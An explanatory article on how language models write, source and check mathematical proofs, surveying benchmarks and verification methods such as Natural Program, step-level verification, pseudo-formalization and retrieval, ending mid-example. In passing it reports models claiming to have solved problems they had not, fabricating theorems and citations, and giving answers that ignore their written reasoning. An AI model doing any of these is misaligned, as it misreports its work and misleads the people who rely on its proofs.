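# How language models justify, source and check the steps of mathematical proofs

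## What does it mean to check a step of a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions and from results that mathematicians have already established. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write proofs for problems ranging from school competitions to open research questions, mostly in the mix of sentences and formulas that textbooks use. These proofs then have to be checked, and increasingly the checker is also a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the proof.

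A language model produces a proof the way it produces any other text. It takes the problem and everything written so far, computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training makes valid mathematics more likely than nonsense, but nothing in this process checks whether a line follows from the lines above it. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models on step-by-step arithmetic with errors mixed into the training data. When this noise was below a critical level, the models learned to work through the steps. Above that level, training shifted towards what the researchers call skip-step reasoning, in which the model's answer no longer depends on the written steps.

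### What counts as a step

The strictest definition of a proof came from David Hilbert about a century ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or comes after both some Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it. In a formal proof, which is a practical version of this idea, someone writes the argument in a language such as Lean and a program checks every inference.

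Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in strict Hilbert form. Mathematicians write natural-language proofs, in which one sentence can stand for many formal lines and the reader fills in the rest. A step in such a proof is one assertion together with the inference meant to establish it. Its premises are the earlier statements, assumptions or known theorems on which it rests. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write and check university-level proofs, gave its expert annotators a workable rule for judging a step. The step must be sound, and it must follow from previous steps, from stated assumptions, or from standard results "whose conditions are satisfied", a requirement that is easy to overlook.

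The generator is the model that writes the proof, and the verifier is the model that judges it. One model can fill both roles, which is called self-verification. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge proofs.

### Right answers and valid proofs

Many of the best-known tests of mathematical ability in language models use problems with a short final answer, usually a number. A program compares the model's number with the correct one, which takes very little computation, and developers can use the same comparison as a reward in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raises two objections to this method. A model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, and theorems often have no number to compare. If the task is to prove that a function is bounded, the question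 already states the conclusion, so good and bad attempts can end with the same line.

Language models sometimes reach the right answer through an invalid argument, and some do so more often than others. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), human judges with olympiad backgrounds graded the reasoning behind answers already known to be correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had scored about the same on answers alone. Invalid arguments may arise partly because problems with a numerical answer invite shortcuts. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found "proof by example" and trial and error more often in solutions that include a final answer. Trying a few cases can produce the right number but cannot prove a general theorem.

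Some bad steps still leave the final answer correct. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly computed the side of a right triangle but justified the step with a fabricated "Cosine Square Theorem" instead of the Pythagorean theorem. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text rather than proofs, 49.5% of the chains of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

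These rates depend on the model, and the 2025 figures are probably too pessimistic for the strongest current systems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between answers and reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, contrary to an earlier report that it grew with size. Even if the gap is small, checking final answers doesn't help with a theorem that has no final answer.

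Graders in 2025 also could not rely on the models to flag their own failures. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) almost always claimed to have solved it. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, of which 114 admitted failure. All but five of those 114 came from o3, whose correct answers often lacked a valid proof.

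Somebody has to read the argument, and that takes time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that paid experts met for two days of intensive review for one recent test of AI systems, and that this process takes half a year or more for a typical mathematical proof. Reviewers also miss errors. When two judges graded the same proof for the Open Proof Corpus, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which puts p at about 5%.

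### One false claim, four possible faults

Consider this claim: every continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded, by the extreme value theorem.

The open interval (0,1) contains the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. A function f is bounded on it if a single number M satisfies |f(x)| ≤ M at every point x. The claim is false because the function 1/x is continuous on (0,1) but not bounded there. For any positive M, the point x = 1/(M + 1) lies in the interval, and 1/x at that point equals M + 1, which exceeds M.

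The extreme value theorem is real. If f is continuous on a closed and bounded interval [a, b], which includes both endpoints, then f attains a maximum and a minimum there and is therefore bounded. The theorem doesn't apply to 1/x on (0,1) because that interval is bounded but excludes its endpoints, and 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0.

A slightly different claim is that the function x² is bounded on (0,1) by the extreme value theorem. This time the conclusion is true, since x² stays between 0 and 1 there, but the stated reason is still wrong because the theorem requires a closed interval. A checker who asks only whether each line's conclusion is true will miss the error, just as a checker who looks only at the final answer will miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct one.

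A generator could arrive at the false claim by at least four routes, and they call for different checks.

A model's proof could cite an invented theorem, such as an "open interval boundedness theorem" that appears in no book. This happened in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven mathematicians tested leading models on ten research questions whose answers had never been public. On a topology question, several runs attributed lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist in their work, and one run made up an entire paper. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) describes how a fictitious theorem name triggers a compiler error in Lean, but a proof written in prose has no compiler to catch it. An invented theorem may also appear without a name or citation, which leaves a citation check with nothing to look up. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level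 Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) quotes a Gemini 2.5 Flash proof that rests on a false statement about two probability measures, introduced as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

A misquoted theorem is harder to catch because a search for its name finds a real theorem. Suppose a proof includes the claim "by the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on any bounded interval attains a maximum". The theorem requires the interval to be closed as well, but a reader can find the omission only by comparing the claim with the theorem's actual wording. *QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system built from several cooperating models. It reports that a common defect in research-level proofs by strong models is citing a source that does not contain the claimed statement.

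The original claim applies a true theorem whose conditions are not met, because (0,1) is not closed. The generator can quote the theorem word for word and name a textbook that contains it, but the step is still wrong. To find the fault, a checker has to test whether the objects in the proof meet the theorem's conditions. In *First Proof*, Shmuel Weinberger reports attempts that relied on a multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic, a number that topologists attach to a space, and gives an infinite space for which the rule fails. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs and confirmed no fabricated citations, but in every proof they found an unsupported claim on which the argument depended. One was a genuine integral formula applied outside its proper setting. The eight proofs came from one mid-sized model and covered only three questions, so they show that the fault exists but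 not how common it is.

A proof can apply every theorem correctly and still contain an invalid inference. For example, if f is continuous on (0,1), the extreme value theorem shows that f is bounded on the closed interval from 1/n to 1 − 1/n for each whole number n ≥ 3, and these intervals fill up (0,1) as n grows. It doesn't follow that f is bounded on (0,1), because each interval has its own bound (for 1/x it is n) and a single number may not work for all of them. Looking up the theorem again won't reveal this error, so the checker has to follow the reasoning. Mohammed Abouzaid found a similar fault in the best answers to his geometry question. The models correctly smoothed a surface near each corner but made mistakes when joining the pieces. In one answer, the adjustment at the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the next step no longer applied.

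Which fault is more common seems to depend on how heavily a proof relies on the literature. Kong and colleagues classified 94 failed proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting and found 13 unjustified leaps and only 2 misapplied theorems. The largest group, 41, had misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing. But their instructions allowed only results famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, which left little room for obscure or nonexistent ones. *QED* reports some defect in "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs whose references no dedicated checker had examined.

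### Reason, source and verdict

A reader can ask a model for three things. The first is the reason for a step. The model might answer "f is continuous, so the extreme value theorem applies", which at least makes the faulty inference visible. The second is the source of the theorem, which might be a textbook page that says the interval must be closed. The third is a verdict on whether the whole proof is correct.

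A good reply to one of these requests doesn't guarantee a good reply to the others. A bad step can have an impeccable source, as in the bounded-function example. A correct verdict can also come with a mistaken explanation. When Kong and colleagues required verifiers to identify the error as well as reject the proof, average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false accept is when it passes a wrong proof, as it would by approving the claim about (0,1), and this lets errors into later work that builds on the proof. A false reject is when it turns down a correct proof. Kong and colleagues describe a verifier that rejected a proof because it started a standard construction from closed intervals instead of open ones, although the two versions are equivalent. False rejects waste good work and may lead someone to rewrite a proof that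 was fine.

The line between them depends on the standard of rigour. Under one set of grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a proof fails if it applies a theorem without verifying its hypotheses. A proof could therefore fail for using the extreme value theorem on a closed interval without stating that the function is continuous, even if the continuity is obvious. The experts in Scientific American's report were more lenient and accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, though some answers were still borderline.

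### Why checking might be easier than proving

A generator has to find a chain of deductions from the assumptions to the conclusion, while a verifier is given the chain and only has to check each deduction. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument for language models, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects it with the older P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the case of the bounded-function claim, noticing that "open" does not match "closed" takes less work than building a theory of continuous functions.

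The argument is strongest for formal proofs, which state every step. A natural-language proof leaves steps out. When a verifier reaches "it clearly follows that", it has to do some proving itself, either by supplying the missing derivation or by showing that none exists.

The evidence is mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes easier verification as the recurring finding in research, but also cites a study of software testing in which models were better at writing test conditions than at telling which ones were correct. In mathematics, Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on the same 31 advanced problems and found only a weak rank correlation, 0.214, between skill at proving and overall skill at checking (1 would mean identical rankings). Better provers tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.784, but some lost this advantage by also rejecting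 valid proofs.

When a model checks its own proof, whatever gap in its training produced an error is still there. A model that treats the extreme value theorem as a theorem about all bounded intervals can write a false step and then approve it, and may approve it again on a second or tenth reading. Repeating the check does not reveal a shared error, which is a mistake that all the verifiers in use tend to miss.

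Before Shao and colleagues trained their generator to evaluate itself, it tended to declare its proofs correct when asked to write and assess them in one go, even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. This weakness varies between models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own responses, while GPT-5 was more reliable in self-critique. Checking the proof with a differently named product may not be enough either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Pro repaired a research proof and that three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a separate verification system, then caught an error that broke the proof. GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT and Codex were all OpenAI products, so a shared error is a plausible explanation, though one case is not enough to confirm it.

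## How can a model be made to state the grounds of each step?

If a verifier shares the generator's mistaken belief about a theorem, asking it to reread the proof and judge whether each step looks right is unlikely to help. A developer might do better by making the model write down everything a step rests on, and then checking whether those grounds are true and sufficient. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport was doing this with his own proofs decades before language models could write proofs.

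### Numbered steps and named premises

Lamport worked on algorithms that run on several processors at once, whose correctness proofs are rarely deep but contain many details to check. In an account of his first article on the subject, *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls losing track of what he had and had not proved. He responded by devising the structured proof, in which every assertion has a number and a short justification that names the facts it uses. Any justification can be expanded into its own numbered list.

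In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) tries this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook. The theorem is that a function f is increasing on any interval where its derivative is positive. Spivak picks two points a < b in the interval and applies the mean value theorem, which gives a point x between them where f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Since f′(x) is positive, f(b) > f(a).

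Asking for a reason for each sentence exposes gaps in Spivak's proof. The proof cannot justify picking two points, because his definition allows an interval with one point or none. It could instead say that it suffices to assume two such points and prove f(b) > f(a). The mean value theorem also requires f to be continuous on [a, b], which follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier that the proof never mentions. Lamport recommends imagining a child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. Those questions can all be answered for Spivak's theorem, but a proof that uses the extreme value theorem to show that every continuous function on (0,1) is bounded would fail, because nobody could justify applying that theorem to an open interval.

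Numbering also determines where an assumption applies. If a proof treats the cases n ≥ 0 and n < 0 separately, steps in the second case may not cite a fact that depends on n ≥ 0. In ordinary prose, the reader often has to work out where an assumption stops applying.

The evidence that structured proofs catch errors is anecdotal. Lamport found a mistake in a well-known topology textbook only when he rewrote the proof as a structured proof. A mathematician who tried to do the same missed the mistake in his handwritten version and saw it when he typed the proof up for Lamport to read. Writers using this format must give a reason for each step, but they can still give a bad one.

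Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set a similar requirement for GPT-3.5. In their format, Natural Program, the model first lists and numbers the facts in a question. It then numbers each reasoning step and cites the items that step uses, as in "#4 (by #2)". To check a step, the researchers show the model only that step and the full text of the items it cites. A solution passes only if all its steps pass.

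When GPT-3.5 judged whole solutions at once, it approved nearly everything. It correctly judged 97% of the valid solutions but only 7% of the faulty ones, an average of 52%, which is barely better than chance. With Natural Program, the figures were 85% and 54%, an average of 69%. Most of the gain seems to come from hiding the material that a step doesn't cite, since checking step by step with all the earlier text visible reached only 57%. Even with that material hidden, accuracy fell to 53% when a worked example of a check was removed from the prompt.

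The problems were mostly school arithmetic, with some puzzles, and the method had trouble even with these. In one task the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. Every step depended on all the previous ones, so the method could not leave any out, and the checks caught 6% of the faulty solutions. Another problem asked how many pennies a girl had, and GPT-3.5 misread it and converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies. The check missed the mistake because the arithmetic was correct.

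Discarding the solutions that failed the check also made final answers slightly less accurate. One discarded solution correctly computed April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but cited only the line with the difference, not the line with March's rainfall. Ling and colleagues were right to discard it if the goal is a proof, but doing so loses a correct answer.

Natural Program needs a generator that cites its premises as it writes, and most proofs aren't written that way. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover the premises afterwards. It defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any of them were removed. A model reads the solution and lists each step's premises. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model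 from Meta, found at least 96% of the premises on each of four collections of problems.

The links between steps also let a program trace the consequences of an error. Suppose a proof claims that 1/x is bounded on (0,1) and infers that 1/x² is bounded there too. The inference is valid because the square of a bounded function is bounded, so a verifier that sees only this step and its premise should approve it. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step that rests on a faulty one an accumulation error. In their method, the model judges each inference, and an ordinary graph search then finds the accumulation errors. On faulty solutions to grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of accumulation errors when it read the whole solution at once and 58% with this method.

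Giving a model only the premises also led to more false alarms. On competition problems, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on solutions with wrong answers from 51% to 70%, but lowered its accuracy on correct solutions from 99% to 92%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gained five percentage points on solutions with wrong answers and lost forty on correct ones, so it did worse overall. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for these tests. The researchers checked 71 of them by hand and found problems with five of the error labels.

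### Writing a step out in full

A school problem contains nearly everything its solution needs, but a research proof also depends on theorems from other papers, which a format limited to citing earlier lines can't include. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) allows outside theorems as premises. Besides listing the premises of each step, the model must attempt an elaboration, which is a more detailed derivation that reaches the same assertion by the same route. If the model can't produce one, the method treats the step as suspect.

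The model sorts whatever the elaboration uses into three sets. The local context, Γ, holds statements from the proof itself, including unstated ones that the text clearly implies, provided they are still in force at that point. Outside knowledge, Σ, holds non-trivial results from the literature. The background theory, T, holds the routine logic and algebra that no mathematician would write out. A step with assertion a is valid if such sets exist with

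Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a

which means that Γ and Σ together yield a by reasoning that uses only T. The statements in all three sets must also be true, or validly assumed, where the step uses them. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, one step goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". There Γ contains the facts that a is an integer and that a² is even, Σ contains the theorem that an integer with an even square is itself even, and T needs only elementary logic.

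Every step starts open. The model may mark it verified once the elaboration is complete and each item in Σ has either a proof or a precise source with a note on why it applies. It may mark a step flawed only if it can produce a witness, meaning a specific false statement, an invalid inference, a contradiction with something already verified, or a misapplied theorem. If the model merely fails to prove a difficult step, the step stays open. The model can also split a step that contains several inferences.

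When the model marks a step as flawed, it runs a confirmation pass to check its own objection, and reopens the step if the evidence for the objection fails. In one run on a valid topology proof, the model decided that a step contradicted a published theorem by Rosenberg and Weinberger. When it checked the source again, it found that the theorem concerned a different construction and withdrew the objection. A ledger records the exact wording of each outside theorem and whether the model has confirmed it. Conclusions that use an unconfirmed theorem are only conditional.

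The process accepts a proof once the model has verified every step, and rejects it as soon as a flaw is confirmed. It also rejects a proof after five consecutive attempts in which the model neither verifies nor splits a step. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that the model found a flaw.

This method relies entirely on written instructions to GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex agent software. No program checks that the model has filled in the three sets correctly, but Sun argues that trying to fill them in correctly is enough to reveal errors.

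### The bounded function again

For the claim that every continuous function on (0,1) is bounded by the extreme value theorem, a first elaboration might contain:

- **Assertion:** f is bounded on (0,1).
- **Γ:** f is continuous on (0,1).
- **Σ:** a function that is continuous on a closed, bounded interval [a, b] is bounded there (the extreme value theorem).
- **T:** elementary logic and the definition of "bounded".

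The item in Σ is true, and any calculus textbook will serve as its source. The elaboration fails in the note on why the item applies, because Γ contains no closed interval on which f is continuous. The model can mark the step as flawed and give 1/x as a counterexample, since this function satisfies everything in Γ but violates the assertion.

The confirmation pass must then check whether the objection is justified. If the proof had included the statement two pages earlier that f is continuous on [0,1], that fact would belong in Γ. The theorem would then show that f is bounded on [0,1], and therefore on (0,1), so the model should reopen the step and verify it. Without such a statement, the flaw remains and the proof fails.

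If the model misremembers the theorem and writes in Σ that a continuous function on any bounded interval is bounded, the derivation still goes through, because the assertion does follow from Γ and this false statement. Only the demand for a proof or a source protects against such an error. Sun analyses a real case from the proof-writing agent Aletheia, which used a false multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic in an otherwise sound deduction where all the rule's conditions held. Weinberger had criticised the same rule in other attempts.

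The argument that covers (0,1) with closed intervals from 1/n to 1 − 1/n needs to be split into two claims. The first is that f is bounded on each closed interval, which the model can verify. The second is that f is therefore bounded on all of (0,1), and 1/x is again a counterexample.

The claim that the extreme value theorem shows that x² is bounded on (0,1) is harder to judge. A charitable reader could apply the theorem to x² on [0,1], where it is continuous, and restrict the result to (0,1). But the instructions forbid the model to verify a step by substituting a different argument, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether this one fills in an omitted detail or corrects a mistake.

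### Twenty-one research proofs

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs connected with the First Proof challenge, 11 valid and 10 wrong. A method got credit for rejecting a wrong proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Wrong proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one verdict on the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
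| Codex with GPT-5.4, one verdict on the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The sentence-by-sentence version tied with the full method at 18, even though it lacked the sorting into Γ, Σ and T and the ledger of theorems. It used the same three states, required the same witness for a flaw and had the same confirmation pass. The full method's additions caught one more wrong proof but rejected one more valid one. The test therefore gives some reason to check proofs in small pieces, with a witness for each objection, but very little reason to prefer the full method unless accepting a wrong proof is much worse than rejecting a valid one.

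A perfect record on only ten wrong proofs also doesn't support much confidence. A verifier that accepted a quarter of such proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. When Sun ran the method ten more times on a shortened version of one wrong proof, which all three rival methods had accepted, it approved the faulty step once. In the runs where it marked the step as flawed, the stated reason was that the step contradicted earlier statements. That is a poor reason, because the step belonged to a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to contradict earlier statements.

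The method rejected three valid proofs, all of which relied on unstated conventions. One answered First Proof's question 7, which concerns certain subgroups of Lie groups, which are continuous groups of symmetries. Specialists in that area take the groups to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the model did not assume it, and the proof fails without it. Once Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the model verified the proof. The model rejected the other two proofs, both for question 10, because a certain matrix might have zeros on its diagonal, which the stated condition allows but experts rule out in practice.

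A much simpler method beat all of these. Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether each proof was correct, and it judged all 21 correctly. Sun suspects contamination, because First Proof's solutions and discussion of them are on the public internet, and Gemini may have learned from them which approaches work. This is plausible, but Sun reports no experiment that would show whether the result came from contamination, a better question or a better model. The GPT-5.4 runs could also be contaminated, although Sun discarded any whose logs mentioned First Proof material.

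### Proofs made of self-contained blocks

In Sun's method, the model works through the proof as its author wrote it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite the proof first. The rewrite stays in ordinary mathematical language but is organised like a formal proof, in blocks that each contain premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion.

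Two kinds of link connect the blocks. The first records which blocks use other blocks' conclusions. These links may not form a loop, because that would make the argument circular. The second records which assumptions a block inherits. If a section opens with "let S be a vector space", the blocks inside it may use S without introducing it again.

The verifier then checks the proof one block at a time. For each block, it receives the block's own and inherited premises, its conclusion and proof, and the statements of the results the proof uses. It takes those results as true but must check that their conditions hold. If the blocks are short and the inheritance is shallow, the amount of text in each check stays within a fixed limit, however long the whole proof is. Barkallah and colleagues prove this and also observe it in practice. They expect this limit to help because language models tend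 to perform worse on longer inputs.

A model that rewrites a flawed proof may correct it without saying so. In the bounded-function example, it could add that f extends continuously to [0,1], and every later check would then approve an argument that isn't in the original proof. The model is therefore instructed not to add anything, remove anything or fill any gaps, and a separate check compares the rewrite with the original. Finally, another model, the calibrator, checks the reported errors against the original proof to determine which are real and which the rewriting introduced.

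For proofs from the First Proof challenge, but not in the other tests, the verifier also looks up definitions and theorems. Every non-trivial term needs a definition, either in the proof or from a credible source on the web. An unfamiliar name or notation is not an error if one consistent reading makes sense of every use. For each cited theorem, the verifier must retrieve the exact statement, check its conditions one at a time, and reject the block if it can't confirm any one of them. It must also try to find a counterexample.

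Barkallah and colleagues used three sets of proofs to compare pseudo-formalization with a single model reading the whole proof. On 200 competition proofs from the Hard2Verify test, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after pooling eight runs, and pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer sound steps. The second set was 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Pseudo-formalization found more of these known errors and made fewer complaints that matched no known error, though both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

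The third set contained 16 proofs from First Proof's second round, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, pseudo-formalization found 66% of them and whole-proof judging found 54%. About three quarters of the errors each method reported matched a real one. Both methods had web search and the same instructions about definitions and cited theorems, so looking things up doesn't explain the difference. But the difference is about three errors, and GPT-5.5 decided which reported errors matched. When the researchers reviewed eight of pseudo-formalization's matches, they disagreed with two.

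Eight runs over the competition proofs cost $264 with pseudo-formalization and $30 without it. For the papers, the costs were $772 and $76. A user could spend the difference on more whole-proof readings, but in these tests extra readings did not match the results of pseudo-formalization, because each one added false alarms as well as finding real errors.

### What isolating a step gains and loses

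All the methods for models described here limit or reorganise the text available to the verifier when it judges a step. This could hide a fact that the step needs, but Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant statements distract the model. Sun suggests that plausible sentences around a bad step lend it credibility, and calls this "context poisoning".

A simpler explanation may be that a block puts an earlier result next to the step that uses it, so the reader of a long proof doesn't have to remember exactly what the result said. Barkallah and colleagues examined a competition proof in which one part showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The block showed the two statements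 together, and the verifier caught the mismatch.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested isolation without the rewriting, giving the model only the problem statement and one original step at a time. It missed more errors and raised more false alarms than a model that judged the same step with the whole solution in view. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, which a model can't detect if the earlier step is hidden. But even with the whole solution in view, judging each step separately took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as one reading of the whole proof.

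In the opposite experiment, the proof was rewritten into blocks, but a model judged the whole rewrite in a single call with nothing hidden. The results were still better than those from judging the original. Writing out the premises therefore helps even without isolation, and isolation helps further once the premises are there. This fits the older result from Natural Program, where each isolated step also came with the statements it cited.

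The calibrator has to restore some context before the final verdict. When Barkallah and colleagues stopped it from checking the block reports against the original proof, performance fell below that of whole-proof judging. The calibrator also regrades every original step, so part of its benefit may come from adding a second judge.

A proof can pass a perfect check of every block and still prove the wrong theorem. Kong and colleagues found that the most common fault in GPT-5.5's failed proofs was misreading the problem or proving the wrong statement. For the First Proof set, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate step that compares the original problem with the theorem the submission proves, looking for extra assumptions, missing cases and weakened conclusions.

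## Does giving a model published theorems and proofs improve what it writes?

A model can list its premises carefully and still misremember one of the theorems among them. Developers can make it less dependent on its memory through retrieval, which means searching for relevant pages of a textbook or paper and giving them to the model before it starts writing. Retrieval doesn't guarantee a better proof, because the search may return the wrong page or the model may misapply a theorem from the right one.

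### From a library to a prompt

By Rolle's theorem, if a function f is continuous on [a, b] and differentiable between the endpoints, and f(a) = f(b), then f′(c) = 0 at some point c between a and b. William Trench's textbook *Introduction to Real Analysis* proves this from two earlier results: the extreme value theorem, by which f has a maximum and a minimum on [a, b], and a theorem that the derivative is zero at any extreme point inside the interval. A retrieval system that helps a model prove Rolle's theorem should find both.

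The developer first builds a library by splitting the textbook into passages, each containing a definition or a theorem, perhaps with its proof. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training makes these vectors similar for passages with similar meanings. The search query is usually the statement to be proved, and the same model turns it into a vector q. The system ranks each passage vector v by its cosine similarity to q:

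(q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Some systems then use a second, slower model to compare the best few hundred passages with the query and put them in a better order, which is called reranking. Finally, a program pastes the top passages into the prompt next to the statement, and the generator writes its proof from that prompt.

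### NaturalProofs and NaturalProver

*NaturalProofs* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assembled a library of about 32,000 theorems with their proofs, and 14,000 definitions. Most came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and the Stacks project, an online textbook of algebraic geometry. Two other textbooks supplied the rest. The models were given a theorem and ranked the library's entries by how likely the theorem's human-written proof was to cite them, but they did not yet write proofs themselves.

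The best model, built on Google's early language model BERT, put 42% of the cited ProofWiki entries in its top ten, compared with 10% for a standard word-matching method. But on Trench's book, which the researchers had kept out of training, word matching found 35% of the cited entries and none of the BERT models found more than 24%.

A year later, the same group moved on to training a model to write proofs. For *NaturalProver* (2022), Welleck, Liu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on about 12,500 ProofWiki proofs, each preceded by the titles of the theorems and definitions it cites. Their full texts would not fit in the prompt, so the model also learned to reproduce the text of each theorem or definition from its title. At test time, it received either the 20 titles that a search ranked highest or the titles cited in the human proof.

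With the human proof's titles, the researchers also tried constrained decoding, a way of pushing the model to use what it has been given. The program samples several candidates for the next step and scores each partial proof by

α × (number of supplied titles used) + (1 − α) × (log-probability of the text)

after putting both terms on the same scale. It keeps the best few and repeats. This raised the share of the human proof's references that appeared in the generated proof from 86% to 95%.

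Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington graded the proofs for a test set of 100 theorems. They rated each proof from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as correct and 3 or more as useful to someone trying to prove the theorem.

| Version of GPT-3 | Correct proofs | Useful proofs | Steps with a reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No titles | 13% | 20% | 30.9% |
| 20 retrieved titles | 24% | 32% | 23.5% |
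| Titles from the human proof | 24% | 35% | 25.8% |
| Titles from the human proof, with constrained decoding | 32% | 45% | 23.6% |

Giving the model retrieved theorem titles produced proofs as correct as giving it the titles cited in the human proof, even though the latter partly outline the answer. Constrained decoding then added eight percentage points, but it also sampled many more candidates, so the extra search may explain some of the gain. Welleck and colleagues did not try constrained decoding with retrieved titles because it would have pushed the model to cite irrelevant theorems.

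Either set of titles cut the rate of invented references from 18% to about 2%, by an automatic measure. The titles did less to prevent misuse. Even in the best version, 15% of steps misapplied a theorem or definition, and 10% cited one that did not justify the claim. The researchers also chose easy theorems, ones whose proofs they could sketch themselves after seeing the title.

### Borrowing a method from another proof

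Later models could read whole passages instead of titles, so researchers could also give them proofs to imitate. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers* (2025), using 100 exercises from four graduate textbooks, including Trench's. They split the books into passages that kept each theorem with its proof, examples and remarks.

A plain search on the text of an exercise often misses the useful passage. For example, one exercise is about averages of random variables with infinite expected value, and the passage that helps is a general theorem that doesn't mention infinite expectation. The researchers' system, Dual RAG, therefore has a model add notes to both the exercise and the theorem. The note on the exercise states that the usual law of large numbers fails because the expectation is infinite, and the note on the theorem lists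 this as a situation where the theorem is useful. These notes make the two texts similar enough for the search to match them. A model then reranks the results by how much they would help with the proof.

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 wrote the proofs. Four graders, all with at least graduate-level training, scored each proof 1 if it was perfect, 0.5 if the approach was correct but there were minor errors, and 0 otherwise. The table gives scores as percentages. The bottom row is the average score across the four books, which supplied equal numbers of exercises.

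| Textbook subject | R1 alone | R1, plain search | R1, Dual RAG | o1 alone | o1, plain search | o1, Dual RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | 62 | 70 | 82 | 54 | 64 | 76 |
| High-dimensional probability | 90 | 94 | 96 | 92 | 92 | 98 |
| Real analysis | 80 | 86 | 90 | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| Topology | 64 | 82 | 88 | 68 | 78 | 86 |
| All four | 74 | 83 | 89 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 84 |

Both models gained about 15 points, and plain search accounted for roughly half of the gain. The test was favourable because the exercises came from the same books as the library, which always contained a relevant passage.

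One of the probability exercises shows what a retrieved proof can add. Let X₁, X₂, … be independent Poisson variables, which are random counts whose variance equals their mean, and let λₙ be the mean of Xₙ. The sum Sₙ = X₁ + … + Xₙ then has mean μₙ = λ₁ + … + λₙ. The exercise is to show that if μₙ grows without limit, Sₙ/μₙ tends to 1 with probability 1.

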